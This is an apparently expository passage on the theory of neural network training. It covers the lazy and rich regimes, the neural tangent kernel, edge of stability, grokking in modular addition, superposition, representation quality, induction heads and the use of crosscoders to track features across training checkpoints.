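These equations come from *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013), which showed that they also describe much larger networks if the units are linear, meaning that each one passes on its total input unchanged. Singular value decomposition, a standard procedure, splits the relation between inputs and targets into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across the inputs with a pattern across the outputs, and its singular value s measures how strongly the two go together. If the starting weights are suitable and the inputs are uncorrelated and equal in scale, the network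 learns each mode as if it were a separate two-weight chain with its own s.

In a small example, a network learns what the members of a category share before it learns what distinguishes them. The network has one input for each of four items and must output two properties per item. A canary moves and flies, a salmon moves and swims, an oak has roots and bark, and a rose has roots and petals. The decomposition gives two modes with a singular value of about 1.73, one for what the animals share and one for what the plants share. Two more modes, with a singular value of 1, separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose. If every mode starts at 0.001, the shared modes reach half their final strength at time 2.15 and the distinguishing modes at 3.45.

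In between, the network has mostly learned what animals have in common but hardly anything about how they differ, so it assigns some flying and some swimming to both animals. The output for "salmon flies" climbs to about 0.35, although no training example contained this error, and then falls back to 0 as the network learns the narrow mode. Saxe and his co-authors later applied the theory to child development in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018). The review *Neural networks* (2023) lists such temporary illusions among the effects the theory captures qualitatively, along with the gradual division of broad categories into narrower ones.

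"Stronger" refers only to correlation in the training data, so a weak mode may well matter most to the user. If the hidden layer has fewer units than modes, the network learns only the strongest modes, one per hidden unit. Depth also pushes learning towards mappings that need few modes, a tendency that *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) describes as a low-rank bias.

Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on 32 items with 1,000 properties each, generated from a branching family tree. They compared the predicted curves with simulations of two networks, a linear one that started from small random weights and one with a non-linear function (tanh). Both networks learned the modes in stages, and the formula was a reasonable approximation, although the random start and the non-linear function delayed learning somewhat. They warned that the close match for the non-linear network probably depended on the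 task. Tanh units are nearly linear when weights are small, so the formula should work well early in training and less well later.

### Two routes to the same function

The order of learning above depends on the small starting weights. With s = 1, the same two-weight chain could have a lopsided start, with a = 10 and b = 0, or a small start, with a = b = 0.03. In both cases the network's output is close to zero at first.

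Multiplying the equation for da/dt by a gives the same result as multiplying the one for db/dt by b, so a² and b² always grow at the same rate and a² − b² never changes. This is the same constant as in the ReLU example. Training stops when ab = 1, so the lopsided start, where the constant is 100, must end with a at about 10.0005 and b at about 0.1. For the small start the constant is 0, and both weights end at 1. The final function is y = x in both cases, but the hidden value ax grows by only 0.005% from the lopsided start and 33-fold from the small one.

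The lopsided network illustrates the lazy regime, and the small-start network illustrates the rich regime. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) defines lazy training as training in which a network continues to behave like its linear approximation at the start. This approximation is the starting output plus the sum of each weight's change multiplied by its starting gradient (here, the gradient of the output instead of the loss). From the lopsided start, the output stays very close to 10bx, and training amounts to finding b. From the small start, the approximation soon fails because each weight's effect depends on the other weight, and both are growing.

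The usual tool for telling the regimes apart is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. For two inputs x and x′, it is

K(x, x′) = sum over all weights w of (∂f(x)/∂w) × (∂f(x′)/∂w)

where f is the network's output. If a small training step uses the example x′, the output for x changes by the learning rate × the error on x′ × K(x, x′). The kernel therefore measures how far learning about one input carries over to another. In the two-weight chain it equals (a² + b²)xx′.

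| | Lopsided start | Small start |
|---|---|---|
| a, from start to end | 10 → 10.0005 | 0.03 → 1 |
| b, from start to end | 0 → 0.1 | 0.03 → 1 |
| a² + b² | 100 → 100.02 | 0.0018 → 2 |
| Time to half the target | 0.007 | 3.5 |

In the lazy regime, the kernel stays nearly fixed. Training is then equivalent to kernel regression, an older statistical method that predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training examples. The network's architecture and random starting weights determine the measure of similarity, and the data do not alter it.

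The two-weight chain is too small to learn a new feature, though. Its hidden value is always a multiple of x, and its kernel can change in size but not in kind. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solved a slightly larger case with several inputs and one hidden unit. With two inputs, w₁ and w₂ for the weights into the hidden unit, and b for the weight out of it, the output is b(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), and the kernel is

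K(x, x′) = b²(x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′) + (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)(w₁x₁′ + w₂x₂′)

Suppose the target is x₁ and the network starts with b = 0.03, w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0.03. The hidden unit then responds only to the irrelevant input, x₂, and the kernel gives agreement in x₂ twice the weight of agreement in x₁. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equal in scale, training ends at b = 1, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, where the kernel gives x₁ twice the weight of x₂. The network has learned both the target function and which input matters. If it instead starts with b = 10 and w₁ = w₂ = 0, it learns the same function, but its kernel still weights the two inputs almost equally.

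### What decides between lazy and rich

Chizat and colleagues give a test that uses only the starting weights. For the two-weight chain it reduces to

κ = |s − ab| ÷ (a² + b²)

The numerator of κ is how far the output has to go to reach the target, and the denominator reflects how strongly the weights already affect the output. A κ far below 1 guarantees lazy training, because small changes in the weights are then enough to carry the output all the way to the target. κ is 0.01 for the lopsided start and about 555 for the small one. Laziness also occurs outside neural networks. Almost any model with adjustable parameters becomes lazy if its output is multiplied by a large enough factor and still starts near zero.

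Laziness depends on more than the overall scale of the weights. The lopsided start is lazy because one layer's weights are much larger than the other's, and the direction of this imbalance also matters. With a = 0 and b = 10, the chain ends at a = 0.1 and b of about 10.0005. The hidden value changes from 0 to 0.1x, while the kernel stays near 100. This network is lazy by the kernel test even though its hidden activation has changed, so the two usual descriptions of the lazy regime, fixed representations and a fixed kernel, do not always agree.

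Kunin and colleagues call a start "upstream" if the imbalance makes the earlier layer learn faster, as it does when b is large, and "downstream" if it makes the later layer learn faster. They found that only balanced starts give rapid feature learning in linear networks, but that an upstream start can speed up feature learning in ReLU networks. A ReLU unit affects the kernel only for inputs that turn it on, so when its incoming weights change direction, different inputs turn it on and the kernel changes, even if b is large. In their experiments, upstream starts also made the early layers of image networks easier to interpret and shortened the delay before generalisation in an arithmetic task.

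Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, extended the exact solutions to linear networks with many inputs and outputs, for initial weights that range continuously from lazy to rich. Where a network falls in that range depends jointly on the overall scale of its initial weights, their relative scale across layers, and the network's shape. The solutions require inputs that are uncorrelated and equal in scale, and a hidden layer exactly as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers.

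Width can make a network lazy too. The output is usually scaled as a sum over N hidden units divided by the square root of N. If every unit shifts by the same small amount in a helpful direction, the output changes by √N times that amount, so with 10,000 units each needs to shift by only 0.01 to change the output by 1. As the width goes to infinity, the necessary shift goes to zero. If the sum is divided by N instead, each of the 10,000 units has to shift by 1, and the network learns features. Simon and colleagues report that theorists now widely accept that infinitely wide networks can learn features, though for a few years the usual scaling seemed to imply that very wide networks could not. Whether they do depends on how the builder scales the weights and learning rates as the network grows.

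### How the regime affects performance

Both regimes can fit the training data, so the difference matters mainly for new inputs. Chizat and colleagues trained ReLU "student" networks to imitate a "teacher" network with three hidden units. When a student started with small weights, the weight vectors of its hidden units turned until they lined up with the teacher's. When it started with large weights, they hardly changed. The student still fitted its training examples, but its error on new inputs grew with the size of the starting weights.

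They then trained two standard image-recognition networks, in widened versions, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Network | Accuracy with lazy training | Accuracy with standard training |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 61.7% | 89.7% |
| ResNet | 56.7% | 91.0% |

The gap is large, but lazy training may not account for all of it. The lazy networks reached only 61.0% and 55.0% on their training photographs, because the linear problem they were solving was ill-conditioned, which slows gradient descent. Chizat and colleagues also cite a specially designed lazy network that reached 77.4%. The results suggest that these image networks, when trained in the standard way, were not lazy and that their success depended on changes in their hidden layers.

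A task that asks whether two things are the same or different brings out the contrast more sharply. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, gave ReLU networks pairs of random vectors (lists of numbers), which they call symbols, and tested them on symbols that had never appeared in training. They first worked out a solution by hand, with only four hidden units. Two units together give the size of the sum of all the numbers in both vectors, and the other two give the size of the difference between the two vectors' totals. The output is

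f = (size of the sum) − ρ × (size of the difference)

and the network answers "same" if f is positive. For identical vectors the difference is zero, so the answer is always right. For different vectors the answer is right with probability (2/π) × arctan(ρ), which is 50% for ρ = 1 and about 94% for ρ = 10.

Rich training led to weights of this kind. The two halves of a unit's incoming weights became parallel in units that favoured "same" and opposite in units that favoured "different". These networks needed few training symbols, and the length of the vectors made little difference. Lazy networks could also learn the task, but they needed far more symbols, and the theory's upper limit on that number grows with the square of the vectors' length. The results held for more complicated tasks with images. The regime therefore influences which algorithm the network learns, and so how it responds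 to new inputs.

### Two regularities in larger networks

Nobody can solve the equations for a large non-linear network, but researchers have found some simple relations that hold approximately in trained ones. One of them, the neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer), concerns the weights in the first layer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues reported in 2024 that after training

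W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ average over the data of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ

Here W₁ is the table of first-layer weights, ∇f(x) lists how fast the output changes with each input, ᵀ swaps rows and columns, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Both sides are square tables with one row and one column for each input. The left-hand entry for inputs i and j is the sum, over the hidden units, of the weight from i times the weight from j. The right-hand entry is the average product of the output's sensitivities to i and j.

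If the output depends only on x₁, the right-hand table is zero everywhere except in the entry for x₁ with itself. The ansatz then predicts that the first layer puts almost no weight on x₂, as happened in the two-input network that started from small weights. A lazy network that started with large random weights on x₂ would violate the ansatz, because it would keep those weights and cancel their effect in a later layer. Agreement with the ansatz is therefore a sign of feature learning. Simon and colleagues call the ansatz heuristic and inexact but often strikingly accurate about the most important directions in the input, and they say theorists can so far only partly explain it.

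The other relation concerns the learning rate. In the direction where the loss curves most strongly, call its curvature λ; theorists call this largest curvature the sharpness. Near a minimum, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum in that direction by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1, a curvature of 15 gives a factor of −0.5, so the weights overshoot but still close in. A curvature of 25 gives −1.5, and each step makes matters worse. The limit is

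λ = 2/η

which is 20 for this learning rate.

In the two-weight chain, with an input of 1, the sharpness at any minimum equals a² + b², which is about 100 at the end of the lopsided route and 2 at the end of the small one. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first step from the lopsided start would raise ab from 0 to 10, overshooting the target of 1. All pairs of weights with ab = 1 compute the same function, but at this learning rate gradient descent can settle only on those where a² + b² is below 20. The learning rate therefore also helps to determine which of many equivalent sets of weights the network reaches, and so how active the hidden unit is.

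Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that training usually keeps working even after the sharpness passes 2/η. When they trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10, using all the examples at every step, the sharpness rose until it was close to 2/η and then hovered there while the loss kept falling. They named this the edge of stability. Damian and colleagues later gave an explanation in which the growing oscillations push the weights towards regions where the loss curves less. The theory is most complete for training on the full dataset at each step. Theorists have only parts of a comparable account for large language models, which train on small batches with more elaborate update rules. It is also not well understood why the sharpness rises in the first place.

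### Is "lazy or rich" too coarse?

Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, argue that "rich" lumps together networks that change in quite different ways. They look at activations instead of weights, which also makes the method usable on recordings from brains. All the activation patterns that a layer produces for one class, such as pictures of cats, form a cloud in the space of activations. If the clouds for different classes overlap or tangle, a simple linear readout cannot tell them apart. The measure they use, manifold capacity, is roughly the number of classes that such a readout can separate for each dimension available to it:

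capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²) ÷ D

R is the radius of a cloud relative to the distance of its centre from zero, and D is roughly the number of directions in which the cloud spreads.

Different combinations of radius and dimension can give a network the same capacity. Clouds with a radius of 0.5 and 10 dimensions have a capacity of 0.5, as do clouds with a radius of 1 and 4 dimensions. Chou and colleagues found that in small networks, both radius and dimension shrank as training moved from lazy to moderately rich. In still richer training, the radius grew again while the dimension shrank further. The lazy-rich scale cannot represent this change in how the networks reach their capacity.

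How much a network changes during training also depends on its initial connections. In one study, recurrent networks, whose hidden units feed back into one another, were trained on simple decision tasks from neuroscience. Networks that began with simply structured (low-rank) connections changed more than the others, so the usual measures would class them as richer learners. But all the networks finished with about the same capacity, and the ones that changed most had started with fewer useful features.

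When VGG-11 was trained on CIFAR-10, its accuracy levelled off quickly while the clouds went on changing through at least four stages. They contracted, became more aligned with one another, moved apart and finally settled.

More feature learning sometimes made a network's features less useful for a new task. Chou and colleagues trained networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, then fitted a new linear readout for the 100 classes of a related dataset. As training became richer, accuracy on the new classes rose and then fell steeply at the rich extreme, while accuracy on the original ten showed no such fall. A network can apparently fit its features so closely to one task that it discards what another would need. The evidence comes from fairly small networks, mostly from their last layer, and the measure requires someone to choose categories in advance. It is unclear how the measure would apply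 to a language model, where no single set of categories defines the task.

### The case for a "learning mechanics"

Simon and colleagues believe results like these are the beginnings of a proper science, which they propose to call learning mechanics, by analogy with the branch of physics that describes how forces move objects. The weights correspond to a moving object and the gradient to the force acting on it. Like the physics of gases, the theory would predict averages over many parts of the network rather than individual weights.

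They point to five kinds of evidence. Some networks, such as the linear ones above, are exactly solvable. Others become simpler as their width or depth grows without limit. Measured quantities in real networks obey simple laws, such as the edge of stability and the neural scaling laws, by which a model's error falls as a power of its size, its data and its computation. Theorists have also begun to explain the settings that engineers used to find by trial and error. Finally, different architectures trained on different data often learn similar representations, although how similar they look depends on the measure used.

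The most practical success so far is a way to choose these settings for large networks. The best learning rate normally shifts as a network gets wider, so a value found on a small model is wrong for a large one. The theory of width shows how to scale the starting weights and learning rates so that training still changes the features at any width, and the best learning rate then stays almost the same. Engineers can tune a small model, which takes less compute, and transfer the result to a large one. This mathematics began with idealised infinite networks and has changed how people train real ones, but it does not yet fully explain why the transfer works so well at ordinary widths.

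Simon and colleagues also respond to the objection that decades of work have produced no theory. They argue that the successes to be explained are recent, that experiments are now cheap and plentiful, and that other sciences took just as long. These points are more a reason for patience than evidence that the theory will come. Others object that language models are far too complicated to derive from first principles. They reply that a partial theory can be useful without covering the whole model, and the transfer of learning rates supports this reply.

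Another objection is that people care about what models do, and a theory of weights and gradients is too fine-grained to describe that. Simon and colleagues agree that such a theory is not enough alone. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability research to biology and the study of a model's behaviour to psychology, and expect all three to be necessary. They also accept that much of what a network learns reflects its data, and want a theory of data as well. Finally, some people expect AI systems to work out the theory before humans do. Simon and colleagues reply that human researchers using AI will probably make the main advances, and that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can follow. The first claim is only a forecast, but overseers will need such a theory even if AI systems find it.

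The solvable cases lack important properties of real models. Deep linear networks have realistic learning curves but can compute only linear functions, while lazy networks can compute non-linear functions but don't learn features. Theorists have solved some special cases where the output is non-linear in both the inputs and the weights, including networks with one hidden layer and simplified versions of attention. They have no general method, cannot reliably predict the exponents in scaling laws, and have not agreed on a definition of a feature.

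The lazy theory may apply best where a model has already learned most of what it needs. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language models stay close to their linear approximation during fine-tuning. Researchers still have to observe the long initial training to learn how it produces a model's features.

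## Observing networks during training: how internal features form

Learning is far easier to observe in an artificial network than in an animal. As Simon and colleagues point out, an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient throughout training. The hard part is knowing what to look for in so much data. It helps to start with a trained network whose algorithm researchers have already worked out. They can then check its checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training, to see when each part of the algorithm appeared.

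### A late jump in accuracy

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a clock with 113 numbers, from 0 to 112, counting returns to 0 after 112, so 60 + 70 gives 130 − 113 = 17. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers to add.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of these sums and tested it on the rest. Each number had its own position in the input, as each person did in the 1986 family trees, so nothing in the input indicated that 60 is close to 61. They also used weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step.

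The network soon got every training sum right but still failed on the unseen ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed generalisation in 2022 and named it grokking. The delay can be much longer. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) describe a transformer that fitted its training examples of division modulo 97 in fewer than 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve the rest.

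### How the network adds

Nanda and colleagues examined the trained network's weights and activations and found that it turns numbers into angles. It does this at several frequencies. At frequency k, the number n becomes an angle of n × k × 360° ÷ 113. For k = 14, the two numbers in the sum 60 + 70 have these values:

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 156.1° | −0.914 | 0.405 |
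| 70 | 242.1° | −0.468 | −0.884 |

The network's first weights convert each number into its sine and cosine. Its attention mechanism and hidden units then combine them, approximately, according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

For 60 and 70, these give about 0.79 and 0.62, the cosine and sine of 38.2°. The two angles add up to 398.2°, which has the same cosine and sine because it is exactly one full turn more. Angles therefore suit clock arithmetic, where going all the way round also makes no difference.

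The last step gives a score to every possible answer. If C is the angle of a candidate answer, its score is

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) × cos C + sin(A + B) × sin C

The angle for 17 is also 38.2°, so 17 scores 1, the highest possible value. But the angle for 25 is 35.0°, so 25 scores 0.998, and a network that used only this frequency could easily confuse the two. The trained network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. If all five count equally, the total is 5 for 17 and about 1.4 for 25.

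Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse, while keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70%. When they removed the ten directions in the hidden activations that carry the five sines and five cosines, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. So the network needed these features, and the rest of its activity made its predictions slightly worse.

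### Gradual change beneath the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training. They used two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before the visible jump. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output. It shows how well the trigonometric procedure works on its own. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when those five frequencies are removed, and it shows how well the network can still answer from memory.

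| Phase | Passes through the training set | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Falls suddenly |

In the middle phase, the network's answers hardly change, but it relies more and more on the key frequencies to produce them, even for sums it has already memorised. Accuracy on unseen sums stays low because the leftovers of memorisation still interfere with the output. Weight decay then removes those leftovers, and accuracy jumps. Because the new procedure forms before this jump, a researcher who tracked only accuracy would have dated the learning thousands of passes too late. Memorising and adding angles both result from changes in the weights, so describing learning only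 as weight change does not distinguish them.

In these experiments, the jump came later with less weight decay, and it never came without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions). Networks trained on enough sums showed no delay. But other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, so weight decay can't be the whole explanation. The features can also form without the delay. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) compares networks that grok modular addition with networks that learn it steadily, and finds that both end up with the same kind of sine and cosine features.

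*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why this network settled on frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. In two-layer networks, each hidden unit starts with several frequencies, which compete during training. Which one comes to dominate depends on how large each is initially and how well its phases line up, and weight decay later removes the others. A network with different random starting weights may therefore use the same algorithm with other frequencies.

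Progress measures are limited because researchers had to decode the finished network before they could define them. The measures also don't transfer easily to other tasks. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that one measure of the sines and cosines tracks progress well for modular addition, while a different one works for multiplication. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when a jump would happen.

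### Superposition: more features than units

Most hidden units in the modular addition network respond to a single frequency. In larger networks, one unit often responds to several unrelated things. This may be due to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units.

The smallest example has two features and one hidden unit. Each feature is 0 when absent and somewhere between 0 and 1 when present. The unit stores their difference, h, and two ReLU outputs try to recover the original values:

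h = feature 1 − feature 2

output 1 = ReLU(h)

output 2 = ReLU(−h)

If feature 1 is 0.8 and feature 2 is absent, h is 0.8 and the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which is correct. If feature 2 is 0.5 and feature 1 is absent, h is −0.5 and the outputs are 0 and 0.5, which is also correct. But if both features are present with those values, h is 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0, which are both wrong.

Sharing the unit is therefore worthwhile only if the features rarely occur together. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, and when present is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average squared error, summed over both features, is p²/3 if they share the unit. If one feature has the unit to itself and the network always guesses the average for the other, the error is p/3 − p²/4.

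| How often each feature is present | Error with sharing | Error without sharing |
|---|---|---|
| In 10% of inputs | 0.003 | 0.031 |
| In every input | 0.333 | 0.083 |

Sharing cuts the error to about a ninth when features are rare, but makes it four times as large when they are always present.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used gradient descent to train a small network to compress five features into two hidden units and then reconstruct them. Some features counted more towards the loss than others. When all the features were always present, the network stored only the two most important ones. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged as two pairs of opposites like the pair above. At 90%, it stored all five, with directions that pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon.

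In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart. If all five directions have length 1, a feature with a value of 1 adds cos 72°, or 0.31, to the reading for each of its neighbours. A negative bias can cancel this small error. The readings for the other two features are negative, so the ReLU sets them to 0. The ReLU's non-linearity is essential, and a purely linear version of the network did not use superposition.

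The experiment shows that gradient descent can produce superposition because superposition lowers the loss. It also explains why studying one unit at a time can mislead. In the pentagon, neither unit stands for any one feature, although each feature has a clear direction across the two units. The experiment does not show how common superposition is in large models, since Elhage and colleagues chose the features themselves and nobody has a list of the features in a language model.

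### One skull, two networks

Superposition is untidy but efficient. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary training also produces a harmful kind of untidiness, which they call fractured entangled representation. A representation is fractured if the network handles a single idea with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if things that should vary separately affect each other. They contrast this with a unified factored representation, in which the network encodes each regularity once and keeps independent factors separate.

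Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position and distance from the centre. Users chose pictures they found interesting, and an evolutionary algorithm produced variants by altering the weights and wiring of the networks behind them. The process had no fixed target, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

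Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved skull network into an equivalent one with regular layers. They then gave the same layout new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the skull. The two pictures looked identical, but the networks produced them differently. Each input is a pixel, so any hidden unit's activations can also be displayed as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and different units corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only at the output. Its hidden units formed a patchwork, with many fine patterns that looked nothing like a skull.

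The researchers also changed one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In the trained network, such changes distorted the picture and usually broke its symmetry. The results were similar for a butterfly and an apple from Picbreeder.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network would look just as orderly if they examined combinations of units instead of single ones. They tried another set of combinations, and also changed many weights at once in random directions, and the contrast remained in both tests. It also remained when they trained ordinary ReLU networks, so it doesn't depend on the unusual units that Picbreeder used. They selected the weight changes shown in the paper, but published all the others.

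The comparison still favours evolution, because the target was a picture that the evolved network already drew. The trained network also saw only one skull, so it gained nothing from finding a rule that applied to other skulls. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might produce a unified representation, perhaps through something like grokking. The modular addition network, for example, started by memorising and ended up with one general procedure.

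It is also unclear whether gradient descent itself is the cause. Picbreeder differed from ordinary training in several ways. Its networks began small and grew, people chose which ones survived, and symmetry appeared long before any image resembled a skull. Kumar and colleagues cite Woolley and Stanley's 2011 experiment in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, where evolution towards a fixed picture produced much larger networks than the original open-ended search. Having a fixed target may therefore matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

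Their evidence from language models is much weaker. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three trials, but failed every time with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. This could mean it had separate procedures for counting different things, but a wrong answer can have many other causes. GPT-4 got such sums right, but that doesn't show it used a single procedure, since the trained skull network's output was also correct.

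### Does the difference matter?

Two of the same researchers have since tested whether a more orderly representation has practical benefits. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly retrained picture networks on one region of an image. In one test, the target changed step by step from a skull with a closed mouth to one with an open mouth, and then back again. After 30 such cycles, the evolved network still drew the rest of the skull well, but the network trained by gradient descent no longer did.

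The advantage disappeared when the new target was the skull with an X painted on one side, a change unrelated to how the evolved network organised the picture. Adding spare units to the evolved network also made it forget more, although the units did not change its output at first. The results support the view that representation affects later learning, but only when the new task fits the representation the network already has.

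Sheppard, Lehman, Stanley and colleagues tried to make gradient descent produce more orderly features. They trained a second network to compress the main network's activations into a few numbers and then reconstruct them. They added the reconstruction error to the main network's loss, so training favoured activations with regular patterns, which are easier to compress. Networks trained this way to draw the butterfly developed more regular hidden units.

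The method also sped up grokking in division modulo 97. The fastest version, combined with weight decay, needed about one-twelfth as many training steps as weight decay alone (comparing medians over eight runs). This suggests that regular features help a network generalise, although the added loss could help in some other way. Computation does not fall by the same factor, because the second network also needs training.

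Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), a separate research group, report more encouraging results for ordinary training in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They generated sequences from five hidden random processes, combining the five outputs at each step into a single symbol. Nothing in the symbol showed that it had five parts. To predict the next symbol well, a transformer has to estimate the state of each process from the earlier symbols. This takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions if the network represents every combination of states, but only 5 × 2 = 10 if it represents the processes separately.

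At the start of training, the activations were spread over about 100 dimensions. By the end, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of their variation, and each process had a nearly separate set of directions. Shai and colleagues then replaced some symbols with random ones, so that treating the processes separately lost useful information. The networks still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred steps. With a lot of noise, they later expanded into more dimensions to improve their predictions.

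Shai and colleagues present this as a reason for optimism about representations. But their networks were small, and the data came from parts that could be separated cleanly, whereas such parts are rarely so obvious in ordinary text. They also measured where the activations hold information about each process, which gives good evidence against entanglement but weaker evidence against fracture, because a network could keep two processes apart and still compute one of them in several places. The skull and the random sequences are extreme cases, and neither shows how orderly a large language model is.

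### Induction heads

Language models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines a simple procedure that forms early in this training. If "Marie Curie" appears in a text and "Marie" then appears again, the procedure makes the model more likely to predict "Curie" next.

The procedure uses two attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token information about the token before it, so the position of "Curie" also contains "follows Marie". When "Marie" appears again, a head in a later layer, called the induction head, finds that position and copies "Curie" into the prediction. The procedure needs two layers and did not form in one-layer models.

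Induction heads appeared within a short period, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, when the loss curve also had a visible bump. In the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text, which Olsson and colleagues measured by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a passage with the loss at the 50th. The appearance of induction heads coincided with this improvement in models of many sizes.

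Changes that coincide can have a common cause, so the researchers also intervened. When they switched off induction heads in small models, the models gained less from earlier text. When they altered the architecture to make induction heads easier to form, the improvement came earlier, and even one-layer models showed it. This is strong evidence that induction heads cause much of the improvement in small models, but most of the evidence for the largest models was correlational.

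### Matching features across checkpoints

Olsson and colleagues knew which procedure they were looking for, but finding unexpected changes requires a way to match features from one checkpoint to the next. Comparing individual units is not enough, because a feature may be spread over many units and its direction may shift during training.

A crosscoder is a separate network that learns one shared list of features for several checkpoints. It receives the activations that each checkpoint produces for the same token, converts them into the shared features and tries to reconstruct all the activations from those features:

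features = ReLU(sum over checkpoints of encoder × activations + bias)

reconstruction at a checkpoint = decoder × features + bias

Each checkpoint has its own encoder and decoder, which are tables of weights, but all checkpoints share the same feature values. Training penalises active features, so only a few are active for any one token. A feature can point in a different direction at each checkpoint and still count as the same feature, because its value is shared. If its entries in one checkpoint's decoder are close to zero, the feature is practically absent from that checkpoint.

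Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used this method on Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, three open language models with about a billion parameters each. Their crosscoders had 16,384 features and used activations from the middle layer. They tested the models mainly on subject-verb agreement, for example whether they gave "are" a higher probability than "is" after "the keys". Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, to more than 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, then stayed level up to 286 billion.

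To find out which features mattered, the researchers estimated how much setting a feature to zero would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb. They did this at each checkpoint, then calculated each checkpoint's share of the feature's total effect. A share near 1 means the feature mattered almost only at that checkpoint. The table gives some results for Pythia.

| What the feature detects | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
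|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "scientists" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the model depended heavily on detectors for particular words and fragments. Later, more of the important features represented grammatical categories. This shift continued after 4 billion tokens, although accuracy had already levelled off. OLMo changed in a similar way over a longer period, and new detectors for abstract categories were still appearing as its training continued to 3 trillion tokens.

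BLOOM learned from text in many languages. Its early checkpoint had separate features for individual languages, such as one for the main verb in English, but in later checkpoints the languages shared more features. By the end of training, one feature responded to relative pronouns in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. The overlap between several European languages dipped before it rose. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer of their most important features with the other languages, and most of the features Hindi did share involved punctuation.

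In modular addition, most of the new procedure formed before the jump in accuracy, whereas in Pythia, much of the change in features came after accuracy on grammar had risen. A network can therefore change internally while its accuracy stays flat, either before or after a jump.

These findings depend on several choices by the researchers. People named the features after reading the text that activated them most, which involves judgement. Features from early checkpoints were often hard to interpret, so some of the apparent shift towards grammar could reflect what people can recognise. A share also doesn't measure the size of an effect, although Bayazit and colleagues reduced this problem by focusing on the features with the largest effects. A crosscoder also describes each feature as a single direction. In the transformers that Shai and colleagues studied, the model's inferences about each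 process took up two dimensions, and a crosscoder might split such a representation into several features.

### From timing to cause

A series of checkpoints shows what changed and when, but the features and the accuracy could both improve simply because training continues. The same problem affects claims about stages. In Pythia, detectors for word fragments appeared before detectors for grammatical categories, but this doesn't show that the model needed the earlier detectors to form the later ones.

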